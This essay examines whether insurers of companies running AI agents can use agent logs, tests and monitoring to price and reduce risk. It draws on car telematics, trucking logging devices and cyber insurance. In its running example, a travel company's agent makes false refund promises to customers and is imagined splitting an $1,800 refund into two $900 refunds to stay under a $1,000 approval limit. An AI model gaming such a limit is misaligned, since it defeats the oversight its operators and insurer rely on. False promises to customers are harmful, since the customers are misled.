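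For each run, the simulation draws a hidden probability of failure. It generates most of the action scores by adding a little random noise to that probability and rescaling it. It then calculates the "correct" price by multiplying the same probability by the average cost of a failure in that type of task. The trace therefore contains a slightly noisy version of the probability used to set the correct price. The appendix also gives two different accounts of what goes into the trace-based price. One lists only trace features and the type of task, while the other includes "expected loss", the quantity that the price is supposed to estimate.

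The flat price is also a weak baseline. In the simulation, the assumed expected loss is about $75,000 for a financial task and about $300 for a document task. An insurer could tell the two apart with one question on an application form. Xu and colleagues also tested a price based on customer and task, without any trace, and it performed better than the flat price. The headline comparison omits the gap between that price and the trace-based one, which would be the fair measure of what logs add.

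The tests on real traces have a related problem. They used 1,000 coding-agent runs from a public dataset, SWE-smith, and paired them with hypothetical customers. Nobody knows what those runs would have cost, so the dollar labels were generated by the same kind of rules that feed the price. For customers with read-only tasks, the trace-based price came within $10 of the label on average. This shows that one formula can reproduce another from shared inputs, but it gives little reason to think either matches what an insurer would pay.

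Xu and colleagues had experts check 300 of the labels, and the experts accepted 295 unchanged. A second expert checked a sheet that already contained suggested answers, which makes agreement more likely. That expert fully endorsed the reasoning about losses in 53.7 percent of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. The audit is evidence that the rules are sensible, but Xu and colleagues accept that it does not confirm the dollar amounts.

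The best evidence that traces predict anything comes from comparing risk scores with the outcomes of 5,000 real coding runs. The measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The trace-based model reached 0.637, a simple count of which tools the agent used reached 0.658, and a neural network that reads the sequence of tools reached 0.676. The neural network gives no reasons that a claims adjuster could check.

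An AUC of 0.637 is only modestly better than chance. The run score alone had an AUC of only 0.548. The curve that converts this score into a probability cannot raise the AUC because it doesn't change the order of the runs, so the rest of the gain must come from something else. A failed coding task is also very different from an insurance claim. In a small customer-service test, the relationship could reverse, with quiet runs failing because company rules had stopped the agent from acting.

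None of this would have helped much with the travel company's refund promises. The rules give any message sent to an outsider a high irreversibility score of 0.8, so a false statement about a fare would score much the same as a true one.

Xu and colleagues get a more useful result when they use the trace to trigger a human review or a sandbox before a risky action, rather than just to set the price. On the 1,000 coding traces, this cut CVaR95 by 72 percent, to $3,069, with interventions in 18.8 percent of runs. Better pricing alone left CVaR95 unchanged. A simple rule that intervened whenever the agent used a dangerous tool did so in 25.7 percent of runs and only reduced CVaR95 to $5,018.

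However, no one reviewed those runs to prevent losses. The calculation assumes that a review removes a fixed share of the expected loss, and it picks runs for review using the same expected losses. A selective check still plausibly beats a blanket one, but the travel company could run such a check on its own servers without sending its insurer anything.

Real claims would settle most of these doubts, but insurers have not covered AI agents for long enough to build up a useful set of closed claims. Xu and colleagues instead checked their categories of loss against 10,037 public cyber incidents and their dollar amounts against 31 public events, from Air Canada's chatbot to a $2.3 billion attack on a payment network. Neither set shows how often agents cause claims. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) does not show this either, because it also calculates premiums by rule from simulated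 losses.

### Why the agent needs a fixed job

Even with claims data, the method would work for only some agents. Xu and colleagues prove that trace data improve the price once an insurer has enough comparable runs, and that the number of runs required grows with the number of features needed to describe each one. An agent with a fixed job needs a limited number of features. If the insurer records 20 features for each action and a run has at most 30 actions, it needs no more than 600 features per run. A general-purpose assistant can take on new tasks with new tools, so the number of features has no such limit. An adjuster would also struggle to say which of the assistant's past runs resemble the one that caused the loss.

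The travel company's refund agent probably qualifies. But the proof also assumes that every run is an independent draw from the same distribution, and the new model in April breaks that assumption. Runs from March may be of little use for predicting runs in May. Xu and colleagues recommend that insurers reassess the risk after a major model upgrade, so some of the history they need will keep going out of date.

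### What logs add when a customer claims

Logs are more immediately useful for settling claims than for pricing, because an adjuster can explain one event without data on many similar ones. It is often hardest to establish who caused the loss. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers limit accumulation risk by excluding losses caused by faults in the underlying model. They add that, without proper logs, an adjuster often can't tell a model fault from a mistake in the customer's own setup.

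Suppose the travel company's policy has that exclusion. The trace shows which fare rules the agent looked up before it promised a refund. If the agent found last year's rules, the mistake was the company's. If it found the right ones, the adjuster can repeatedly give the model the same question and rules without the company's instructions and software. If the model misreads the rules about as often as the agent did, the model is probably at fault. If it answers correctly every time, the adjuster would next check the company's standing instructions, which may have included a direction to reassure anxious customers.

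If the exclusion applies, the travel company must pay the $1.2 million itself and can recover at most $60,000 from the provider. Good records can prove a policyholder's claim, but they can also show that an exclusion applies.

Sometimes the test will be inconclusive. The model and the instructions may both have contributed, or the provider may have withdrawn the version that made the promise. Trout and colleagues add that an agent may have acted on a web page that has since changed. A log that stores only the page's address would be little help, so the company needs to keep the content the agent read.

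Xu and colleagues sort claims by how much a trace can prove. A trace that directly shows a deletion or a payment is strong evidence. When a customer acted on an agent's advice, an expert has to connect the advice to the loss, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the customer share the cost of such claims. They consider traces unreliable when people and agents decided together or an attacker hid instructions in material the agent read. The refund suit falls between the strong and weak cases because the text would prove what the agent promised, but not that each passenger relied on it.

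The records an insurer needs also depend on what the policy covers. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Cowbell's policy covers model drift, algorithmic discrimination and actions that exceed an agent's authority. The trace of one run can show that an agent exceeded its refund limit, but a company needs comparable records from many runs, including ones that nobody complained about, to show drift or discrimination.

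The insurer can use telemetry in all these ways without seeing any of it before a claim, as long as the company keeps full traces for long enough and hands over the relevant ones.

### Counting the policies that share a model

To manage accumulation risk, the insurer needs information about all its customers before anything goes wrong. A record of each customer's model version would let it add up how much it could owe if one version failed. If 300 customers with $1 million limits use the same version, the most it could owe is $300 million. It could then stop adding customers who use that version, buy more reinsurance, or warn all 300 on the day someone finds a fault. The insurer could also ask for the version on the application form, but the answer may be out of date within months.

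Measuring an insurer's total exposure does not reduce it. Xu and colleagues prove that when a shock shared across policies has probability q, the variance of the average claim never falls below q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)², however many policies the insurer sells. Here μ₁ is the average claims cost per policy in a year with the shock, and μ₀ is the average in a year without it.

If the earlier insurer with 1,000 policies faces a 1 percent chance each year of an update that causes 300 claims of $400,000, its average cost per policy is $4,000 in a normal year and $120,000 in a year with such an update. Ordinary, independent claims give that average a standard deviation of about $1,260, which the insurer could halve by selling four times as many policies. The shared update contributes a standard deviation of about $11,500, nearly twice the $6,000 premium, and selling more policies to users of the same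 model would not reduce it.

Version names can also understate the risk that customers will fail together. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports the broker's concern that developers who chase the same benchmark scores make their models more alike, so customers of different providers may suffer similar failures. It also cites a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider that cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion. An insurer that tracks only models would miss that two customers depend on the same cloud company. Still, version and supplier data reveal very little about a customer's business, and they let the insurer measure shared exposure, which it cannot do by examining customers one at a time.

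### Repeated tests as a source of prices

An insurer can estimate an agent's probability of failure now by testing the current system instead of waiting for claims. Trout and colleagues regard performance evaluations as a temporary substitute for claims statistics, because these evaluations estimate how often a system fails in normal use. Red teaming helps the insurer estimate severity by showing how much damage an attacker could get the agent to do.

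An insurer needs both test results and usage data to set a price, because it can't get the error rate from usage counts or the number of conversations from a test. In the earlier example, the refund agent got 12 of 1,000 fare questions wrong, an error rate of 1.2 percent. If 4,000 of its 40,000 monthly conversations involve such questions, it gives about 48 wrong answers a month. At the company that handles 2,000 conversations a month, it would give two or three if the share of fare questions were the same.

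Rare failures are harder for testers to find. An agent that makes no serious mistakes in 1,000 trials could still make them in up to 0.3 percent of conversations, at 95 percent confidence, which is up to 120 a month if it handles 40,000 conversations. Telemetry covers every conversation, but a person or program still has to recognise the mistakes, and the travel company's own staff missed its agent's mistakes for a month.

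Gallagher Re concludes in a June 2026 report, quoted by Proeve, that current tests "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose". Global Reinsurance explains that the report mainly criticises benchmarks, which score models on fixed tasks in controlled conditions. Pocock, summarising the report in *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, says that insurers need to understand how models behave in practice, and that independent evaluation is harder because developers restrict access to some powerful models.

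That criticism applies less to a test built around one company's agent, fare rules and approval limits. Trout and colleagues also consider benchmarks too blunt for pricing a specific deployment. But Proeve's objections apply to tailored tests too. The measured error rate changes with the questions, the evaluator and the model version, and an insurer that runs its own tests is not an independent judge. Proeve has seen no public demonstration of an insurer using an AI signal to estimate the frequency and severity of losses, then setting a price from those estimates. Telemetry has no such demonstration either, so its advocates can't claim that it already works better than testing.

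For now, tests probably give a better estimate than telemetry of how often an agent fails. Telemetry shows how much the agent is used and when the estimate may be out of date. The travel company's error rate of 1.2 percent comes from tests of the model it was running in March. When the settings log shows a new version on April 14, the insurer knows to ask for another test.

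## Whether being monitored makes the insured more careful: evidence from car insurance

Telemetry could show the insurer when an error rate is out of date, and it might also lower that rate. A travel company may decide not to raise its refund limit if it knows the insurer will see the change. Economists have modelled this effect since the 1970s, and car insurers have tried monitoring drivers on a very large scale. There seems to be no comparable evidence for companies that run AI agents, so this part of the case for telemetry depends on how far the evidence about drivers applies to them.

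### Care that the insurer cannot see

The economists Steven Shavell and Bengt Holmström published the standard models in separate papers in 1979. Shavell asked how much cover an insurer should sell when it can't see how careful the customer is, and Holmström asked when an imperfect signal of someone's effort is worth writing into a contract.

Suppose the travel company could pay someone $20,000 a year to check its agent's replies, and that checking would cut the yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 10 percent to 6 percent. (These chances are far higher than the 1 percent used earlier, to keep the arithmetic simple.) Checking would then reduce the expected loss by $40,000 a year, twice what it costs.

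With full insurance, though, the company would pay the $20,000 and the insurer would get the $40,000. If the insurer can't see whether anyone checks, the company has no financial reason to do it. The insurer expects this and charges for a 10 percent risk. A deductible gives the company a reason to check only if 4 percent of it is more than $20,000, so it must be above $500,000. The table compares the options, assuming that the insurer charges only for expected claims.

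| Arrangement | Premium | Spending on care | Expected loss the company bears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover, care unseen | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Deductible just above $500,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Full cover, care monitored | $60,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $80,000 plus the cost of monitoring |

Monitoring is therefore better than full cover with no care taken, as long as it costs less than $20,000. Its advantage over the deductible is smaller. The two cost the same on average before the cost of monitoring, but the deductible leaves the company with a 6 percent chance of losing $500,000. A large company might accept that risk and skip the monitoring, but a small one might go bankrupt. A deductible is also a weak deterrent if the company can't pay it. The travel company's actual deductible is $50,000, so checking would save it only $2,000 a year in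 expected losses.

Holmström showed that even a noisy record is useful if it reveals something about care that the loss alone doesn't. How noisy the record can be depends on how much the premium changes with it. Suppose the insurer charges $60,000 when the record shows checking and $100,000 when it doesn't. If the record exposes a careless company with probability q, carelessness costs it an extra $40,000 × q on average. That exceeds the $20,000 cost of checking only when q is above one half.

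The company must also be unable to fake the record cheaply. If an employee can click "approve" on every reply without reading it, for $5,000 a year, the company saves $15,000 a year compared with paying someone to read the replies.

### A million American drivers

Jin and Vasserman's *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021) is the most informative test of the model with real claims. It uses a large American car insurer's records on more than one million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, along with the prices that competitors would have offered. New customers could volunteer to plug a device into their car for up to six months. The insurer scored their mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, and gave them feedback during monitoring, including beeps from the device. Volunteers got an immediate discount, which averaged 4.6 percent in the states used for the pricing analysis. At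 renewal, the insurer adjusted their price again, lowering it by about 7 percent on average, although a bad score could raise it.

Comparing volunteers with everyone else would confuse the effect of being watched with the fact that safer drivers may be keener to volunteer. Jin and Vasserman instead compared volunteers with themselves. If the device makes people drive more carefully, their claims should rise once it comes out. Claims can also change over time for unrelated reasons, so they subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same period. This is called a difference-in-differences design:

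effect = (claims after − claims during, for monitored drivers) − (the same change for unmonitored drivers)

Jin and Vasserman counted liability claims, which are harder to leave unreported because they involve another driver. The average customer made about 0.05 of these claims per six months, or one every ten years. Volunteers made 0.009 fewer claims while monitored than afterwards, a reduction of 23 percent. The average volunteer had the device for only 142 days, and adjusting for that gives a reduction of 29.5 percent for a full six months. When they repeated the calculation for later periods, when nobody was monitored, they found no effect. That makes it less likely that the two groups' claim rates were diverging for some other reason.

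Volunteers were also safer drivers to begin with. During the first six months they made 0.014 fewer claims than similar customers without the device. Changes in their driving account for 0.009 of that difference, or 64 percent, and the rest reflects who signed up. An insurer that credited monitoring with the whole difference would have overstated its benefit by more than half. The scores also predicted claims after monitoring ended. The fifth of volunteers with the best scores were 60 percent safer than unmonitored drivers, while the fifth with the worst were 40 percent riskier. In car insurance, telemetry therefore helps with both adverse selection and moral hazard.

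Drivers disliked being monitored. Jin and Vasserman estimated from drivers' choices that the average customer would need to expect a gain of $93, about 12 percent of a year's premium, to agree to monitoring. That figure reflects the loss of privacy, the hassle, the effort of driving carefully and any mistaken beliefs about the programme. Riskier drivers disliked monitoring more.

The programme still created a net gain of $13.30 per driver per year, or 1.7 percent of premiums. Customers gained $11.60 and the insurer $7.90, while competitors lost $6.20. The average is small partly because it covers the whole market, and only about 3 percent of drivers took part. Without the change in driving, the gain would have been $4.80, so safer driving accounts for 64 percent of the benefit. (It is a coincidence that this matches the share of the gap in claims.)

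These drivers volunteered, which is the biggest caveat in applying the result to a compulsory programme. About 27 percent of those who started dropped out, nearly all during a two-month grace period in which the insurer showed them their projected discount. Jin and Vasserman warn that people who stay out may be less able to change how they drive, so the average effect across all customers is probably smaller than 30 percent. They don't extrapolate to a programme with much higher participation, and they can't separate the effect of the discount from the effect of drivers knowing they are monitored.

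### How a discount can become a requirement

If enough good customers accept monitoring, an insurer may not need to require it, because the customers who refuse will look riskier and have more reason to accept it too. Economists call this unravelling and usually cite Paul Milgrom's 1981 work on disclosure.

If an insurer can't tell apart five companies with expected claims of $2,000, $3,000, $4,000, $5,000 and $6,000, it charges each of them the average, $4,000. It then offers an accurate price to any company that shares telemetry. The two safest accept. The average for the remaining three is now $5,000, so the insurer raises their price to that, and the $4,000 company accepts as well. The price for the last two rises to $5,500, and the $5,000 company accepts too. Only the riskiest company still refuses, so the insurer can infer its risk from the refusal.

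Now suppose that sharing telemetry costs each company $1,200 in engineering time and lost privacy. The $2,000 company still agrees to share. That raises the price for the others to $4,500, so the $3,000 company shares too. The remaining three then face a price of $5,000. The safest of them would save only $1,000 by sharing, so three of the five companies stay unmonitored.

Jin and Vasserman found that the market had stopped short of unravelling to the point where every driver was monitored. The average cost of being monitored, $93, kept many drivers out, and the insurer couldn't just charge them more because they could move to a competitor. It hadn't raised prices for unmonitored drivers, mainly to placate regulators. In a model that let the insurer set its most profitable prices, the surcharge for these drivers was only 2.7 percent and the initial discount for monitoring was 22.1 percent.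 Even then, the monitored share of the market rose only from 3.0 to 4.4 percent. The paper's current abstract keeps the 30 percent result but no longer mentions unravelling, so the explanation for why the market didn't fully unravel deserves less weight than the measured effect on claims.

Competitors may also choose to keep insuring people who don't want monitoring. Chen and Jiang's *Effects of Monitoring Technology on the Insurance Market* (2019) uses a theoretical model of two car insurers to show that when one adopts monitoring, the other may have no reason to follow, even if the technology is free, because the two can make more money by serving different drivers.

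AI cover has far fewer sellers than car insurance, so a company that refuses monitoring has fewer other insurers to choose from. The type of data probably matters more. A history of model versions is easy to share and reveals little, so if insurers offered a discount for it, sharing it could become close to a requirement. Sharing full traces is a much greater burden, and many safe companies might reasonably keep them private. An insurer that treated every refusal to share traces as a sign of bad risk would misjudge those companies.

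### Randomised trials and the role of feedback

Other studies mostly agree that drivers improve, though they measure driving rather than claims. *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2019) followed customers of a usage-based programme for up to 26 weeks and found that they drove more safely after joining. *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review of earlier work that hard braking fell but mileage did not. This is probably because people can brake more gently but still have to get to work. The 2019 study could not compare these customers with similar drivers outside the programme, because the insurer had sensor data only on those who joined.

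Ebert and colleagues dealt with that problem by randomly assigning 1,449 drivers to groups. A phone app recorded everyone's driving for six weeks. For the next twelve weeks, three groups received weekly feedback and could earn up to $100 for safe driving, while a control group received neither. Relative to the control group, speeding fell by 11 to 13 percent, hard braking by 16 to 21 percent and rapid acceleration by 16 to 25 percent. Handheld phone use did not improve.

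The app also recorded the control group, so these reductions are the effect of feedback and money beyond any effect of being monitored. Drivers in the three groups earned on average only $2.67 more than they would have by driving like the control group. This suggests that the feedback caused much of the reduction, or that people respond to the prospect of a reward without calculating its size.

A 2024 trial among a large insurer's customers tested feedback and financial rewards separately and together. Delgado, Ebert and colleagues, in *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, found that weekly feedback comparing drivers with others, combined with a delayed reward, cut phone use by 15 percent. Neither the feedback nor the delayed reward worked alone, and doubling the reward did not help. If this applies to AI insurance, a company may not respond to telemetry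 that only leads to a slightly different premium a year later. It would need to be told promptly if, for example, its review rate had collapsed, and to have money at stake in the result.

Ebert and colleagues found that drivers' improvements lasted for another six weeks after the rewards stopped, whereas Jin and Vasserman found that claims rose once the device came out. These results may be compatible, because the trial's participants knew that the app was still recording them, and six weeks is a short time in which to lose a habit. Jin and Vasserman's result is the safer guide for insurers because it comes from a longer period and from actual claims. Insurers should therefore expect at least some of the extra care to end when the monitoring does.

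None of these randomised results shows fewer crashes. *FEEDBACK trial* sets out a plan for a larger experiment that would measure crashes.

### Truck drivers who rested more and drove worse

The strongest evidence against relying on monitoring comes from American trucking. Federal rules limit truckers' working hours to prevent accidents caused by fatigue, but drivers could easily falsify paper logbooks. A 2015 rule from the federal truck-safety regulator (FMCSA), *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents*, required nearly all trucks to carry a device that recorded working hours automatically. The requirement took effect in December 2017, and strict enforcement began in April 2018. The government expected it to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

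Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, measured the rule's effects using millions of roadside inspections and crash counts. Many large carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the rule barely affected them and they served as a comparison group. University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* reports that, among carriers with a single truck, violations of the working-hours rules fell by 43 percent, while unsafe-driving violations such as speeding and following too closely rose by 26 percent. Crashes among small carriers did not fall relative to those among large carriers and may have increased.

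Balthrop explained the likely reason in Lockridge's trade-press article *ELD Mandate* (2022). A driver who can see that only 20 minutes of legal driving time remain has a strong incentive to hurry. The device measured only hours, and the drivers still had the same loads to deliver. Lockridge reports that accidents rose by 11.6 percent for single-truck operators and 9 percent for carriers with two to 20 trucks, but Scott and colleagues are more cautious in their own abstract about whether crashes rose at all.

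In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding about speeding, saying that violations across the industry had fallen dramatically. He compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after, but the rule was already in force for more than three months of the earlier period. His industry-wide total also has no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the study he disputes. FreightWaves' *DOT* reports that the US transport department has also said confounding factors make the rule's effect on safety hard to isolate. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that crashes did not clearly fall than the claim that they rose. Even the lack of a clear fall is a poor result, given how much the rule improved what it measured.

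The same thing could happen at the travel company. Suppose its insurer scores it on the share of large refunds that an employee approves. The company could improve its score by moving the employee who reads the agent's conversations to the refund queue. Nobody would then be reading what the agent tells customers about fares, the source of the $900,000 lawsuit.

### What carries over to companies that run AI agents

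Part of the car result should carry over to AI systems, and may be stronger there. A driver has to resist bad habits on every trip, but a company can restore a $100 approval limit once and the software will apply it to every refund. The settings log also records that safeguard directly, whereas a car insurer has to infer care from hard braking. The $20,000 example describes safeguards that are either on or off fairly well, because the insurer can see whether they are on and charge more if they are off.

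Measuring whether monitoring reduces claims will be much harder. Jin and Vasserman's main comparison used more than 750,000 drivers per period. If AI policies have a 1 percent yearly chance of a claim and monitoring cuts it by 30 percent, an insurer would need about 15,000 monitored and 15,000 unmonitored policies for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. The insurer imagined earlier has 1,000 policies. Its customers' 40,000 monthly conversations don't make up for the shortage, because all the conversations at one company depend on the same model and settings. An insurer could get quicker results by measuring behaviour, such as how often staff reject refunds, as the driving trials did with braking, but the trucking study gives reason to be cautious about using behaviour as a substitute for claims.

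A driver's risk is also more stable than an AI agent's. Six months of tracking gave the car insurer information about a customer that stayed useful for years, so the device could come out. An agent's record becomes less useful with each new model, and drivers took less care once monitoring stopped. An AI insurer would therefore have to keep monitoring, and the customer would bear the cost every year instead of once.

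Control of an AI agent is also divided among several parties. Jin and Vasserman's car study looked only at policies with one driver and one car, so the device recorded the driving of the person who bought the policy. At the travel company, a finance manager buys the policy, an engineer sets the refund limit, an employee reviews refunds and the model provider changes the model. A higher premium comes out of the finance manager's budget. It affects the engineer only if the company passes the pressure on, and it won't affect the provider unless many customers complain or leave. Monitoring can lead the company to supervise its agent better, but not make it responsible for a choice that only the provider can make. Trucking had a similar problem, since drivers responded to their own pay and deadlines regardless of what the regulator intended.

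### Gaming the measured score

Once a score affects the price, a customer can improve the score without reducing the risk. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) shows how precise the instructions for doing so could be. It uses synthetic data modelled on a Canadian usage-based programme to find changes that would lower a driver's predicted claim rate. For one driver who mostly travelled in the evening rush hour, moving those trips to the morning and eliminating extreme acceleration and braking lowered the predicted rate from 22 percent to 7 percent. Gentler braking may well reflect safer driving, but the prediction is based on differences in claims between drivers, so it does not prove that these changes would make one driver three times safer.

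A driver can even improve a braking score by failing to brake. Ebert and colleagues texted participants that they should still slam on the brakes if necessary to prevent a crash.

Scores also draw attention away from whatever they measure badly. In Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026), Ebert attributes the lack of improvement in phone use to the app's default settings being too lenient. The average participant handled a phone for 6 percent of driving time and received the equivalent of an A, so drivers seem to have concluded that they should work on something else. Some risks barely show up in the data. *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (2026) notes that one established method detects aggressive driving well but seems less successful with drowsy or inattentive driving. The agent's false promises about fares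 are similarly hard to detect because they sound polite and confident.

Larger firms may be better at improving their safety scores without becoming safer. Lockridge describes a second study, by Scott and Balthrop, of a federal programme that lets trucking companies ask the regulator to disregard crashes they could not have prevented. Carriers with more than 5,000 trucks disputed 9.2 percent of their crashes, while carriers with one truck disputed 0.1 percent. Compared with counting all accidents, counting only at-fault accidents made large firms look 25 percent safer than independent drivers, but it did not improve predictions of future accidents. If AI insurers let customers decide which agent errors count as incidents, companies with compliance departments will probably exclude more errors and look safer as a result.

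The travel company's agent could split an $1,800 refund into two of $900 to stay under a $1,000 limit. If the insurer worried that staff rejected too few refunds, staff could reject some valid ones, which would improve the score but create new complaints.

An insurer could make its score harder to game by keeping the formula secret. The car insurer did this in part, since drivers knew which behaviours counted but not how the insurer converted them into a discount. But secrecy also makes a score harder to learn from, and the trials suggest that drivers improve when someone tells them what to fix. It might be better to tell the insured company exactly what the insurer measures, then have an outside reviewer read a random sample of conversations that the company did not choose. The sample would cover behaviour that the score leaves out, and the company could not prepare for it without supervising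 all of its agent's conversations.

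## Whether insurers act on the data they collect: evidence from cyber insurance

An insurer will pay a reviewer to read that sample of conversations only if it plans to use the findings. Cyber insurers have had to decide what information about their customers is worth paying for since the late 1990s. They have tried audits, questionnaires, scans and data feeds, and what they asked of customers has depended at least as much on competition as on how useful the data was.

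### Three decades of asking about computers

The first cyber insurers had almost no past claims on which to base prices. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) quotes Ty Sagalow of AIG, who treated an attack that knocks a website offline as if it were a fire and asked technology executives how long such an attack might last and how often it might happen. Sagalow called the answer "a complete guess". Insurers used auditors to learn about individual customers. AIG took 25 percent off the premium if a security association had audited and certified the customer. The broker InsureTrust tested clients' networks and told clients how to rebuild them. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best performers in the industry spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar helping clients avoid losses.

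That kind of attention suits large customers. Thirty percent of a $500,000 premium is $150,000, enough for a thorough audit, while the same share of the travel company's $6,000 premium is $1,800, which might pay for a day of an auditor's time.

Between about 2007 and 2017, more insurers entered the cyber insurance market, and many replaced audits with questionnaires. Customers bought from whichever insurer had the shortest form and required the fewest safeguards. Insurers had little reason to spend money finding out which customers were risky, because claims were low relative to premiums. In 2018 the median loss ratio on American cyber policies was 35 percent, compared with 62 percent for property and casualty insurance generally. Some insurers told regulators that they based their prices on guesswork or on what competitors charged.

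Then ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, became the main source of claims. AIG's loss ratio rose from 36 percent in 2018 to 131 percent in 2021. Insurers raised prices and reduced cover, which meant they could make demands of customers again. By 2022 most required multi-factor authentication (MFA). They also began to inspect customers' systems themselves, some by buying or hiring specialist firms.

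### What a form, a scan and an inside feed can see

Gallagher Re's *Looking from the Outside-In* (2022) compares the three main sources of data. Gallagher Re advises insurers on this kind of data, so it stands to gain if they use more of it, but it is fairly candid about the data's limits.

A questionnaire describes how a customer has designed its security. It is the only one of the three that covers people and procedures, such as who takes charge during an attack. However, the customer may be wrong about its own systems.

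An external scan checks the systems a company exposes to the internet for weaknesses, such as a server that accepts remote logins from anywhere or a program with a known, unfixed flaw. The insurer doesn't need the customer's permission or time, and can repeat the scan all year. Early scans took days, but by 2022 they took minutes, which made them cheap enough for small policies. Scans sometimes match internet addresses to the wrong company, most often with large multinationals. They may also report a weakness that another safeguard already covers. Such a false alarm can still be useful to the insurer, because attackers run similar scans and may target a company that only looks vulnerable.

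An inside feed comes from software within the customer's network or from its cloud account. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers share a security score automatically with an insurer. Only an inside feed can reliably show whether a safeguard is on and how far an intruder could get. Gallagher Re calls it the "crown jewel" of underwriting data, but found that many companies were reluctant to give an insurer that much access.

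| What the insurer wants to know | Questionnaire | External scan | Inside feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone on the internet reach this server? | What the customer believes | Usually | Yes |
| Does every server login need MFA? | What the customer believes | Rarely | Yes |
| Could an intruder spread through the network? | Partly | No | Largely |
| Does the staff have a plan for an attack? | Yes, on paper | No | No |

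An insurer can collect data without acting on it. In the "check and collect" approach that Gallagher Re describes, underwriters compare the scan with the customer's form and perhaps ask a few more questions, but the scan doesn't directly affect the price. Specialist agencies that underwrite on behalf of insurers went further, and some bought scanning companies. Older insurers had to fit the results into systems built for other purposes, and in 2022 many still doubted that scans could predict claims.

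### A signed statement about MFA

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber cover in March 2022. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), Travelers says the application stated that ICS required multi-factor authentication (MFA) for email, remote network access, and access to its servers and other internal systems. The company's president signed the statement. The policy had a $1 million limit and began on April 4. In May, a ransomware gang attacked the servers.

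Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had used MFA only on its firewall. In July it asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which would cancel it from the start because of a material misstatement. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that ICS had already suffered a ransomware attack in December 2020, in which hackers used an administrator's username and password, the kind of access MFA is meant to prevent. ICS disclosed that attack when it applied and said it had since improved its security. Travelers therefore had good reason to check, but it appears to have relied on the signature.

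No court decided who was right. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that in late August both sides asked the judge to declare the policy void from the start, with each paying its own legal costs. This left ICS without cover for the attack or for any other claim under the policy.

Checking answers only after a loss saves the insurer money, because if two customers in a hundred make a claim, it investigates two companies instead of a hundred. But it prevents no attacks, and a customer who made an honest mistake learns of it when it most needs the money. An internal check in March would probably have shown that the servers lacked MFA, and ICS could then have added it or gone without the policy. An external scan would probably have missed the problem. One verified check before the policy began would have been enough, without continuous monitoring, because according to Travelers the statement was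 false on the day ICS made it.

### The argument that better data will go unused

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who co-wrote the history above, argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that cyber insurance has helped companies pay for incidents but has done little to prevent them. They think AI insurers will be as lax as cyber insurers once were.

They first point to poor data. Companies hid most incidents because they were only required to report breaches of personal data. Data on the incidents insurers did know about became outdated as attackers changed tactics, and the ransomware surge of 2019 and 2020 took the industry by surprise. Insurers also lacked good evidence about which safeguards work, partly because lawyers sometimes kept details about safeguards out of incident reports.

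Assessing each customer was also hard. A company can truthfully say it uses MFA but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Finding those accounts takes expertise that most insurers don't have. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe brokers and clients pressing insurers to keep assessments light, so an insurer that pays for this expertise may still lose the customer.

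So most insurers set prices by revenue and industry. This can keep an insurer solvent, but it gives customers no reason to be careful. If its premium depends only on its revenue, the travel company saves nothing on insurance by paying someone $20,000 a year to check its agent's replies.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still, because the systems are more complex, they change faster, and there is even less agreement on how to make them safe. But they think insurers may do well with self-driving cars, whose crashes are frequent and hard to hide, and they note that a few insurers already sell narrow guarantees of a model's performance. They also accept that AI often fails by accident, whereas a cyberattack nearly always involves an attacker who adapts. For an agent with a fixed job, I think this difference matters more than they allow. The travel company's agent doesn't adapt to get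 around the insurer's safeguards, so its error rate stays informative until the model, the instructions or the customers' questions change.

Telemetry would weaken part of their argument. The travel company's software already records its approval limit, so reading that setting costs far less than sending someone to find forgotten accounts in a large network. But telemetry would not relieve the competitive pressure on insurers. If one insurer demands a year of logs and a rival asks for a two-page form, the rival will win customers, including some careful ones who don't want the trouble.

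Trout and colleagues agree that competition led cyber insurers to skip basic checks, and they think reinsurers could counter this pressure. Reinsurers take about half of all cyber premiums, so they could refuse to back insurers that skip the checks. Trout and colleagues argue that if reinsurers had done this earlier, multi-factor authentication might have spread in time to limit the surge in ransomware. They also expect AI insurers to find it easier to pool data, because an agent's error rate doesn't help an attacker or identify a customer the way details of a breach might.

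### What the loss ratios show

Trout and colleagues also dispute the claim that cyber insurers achieve little. From 2018 to 2024, the best quartile of the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups had an average loss ratio of 29 percent. The gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. Trout and colleagues infer that disciplined insurers, which choose customers carefully and help them prevent losses, have fewer and smaller claims.

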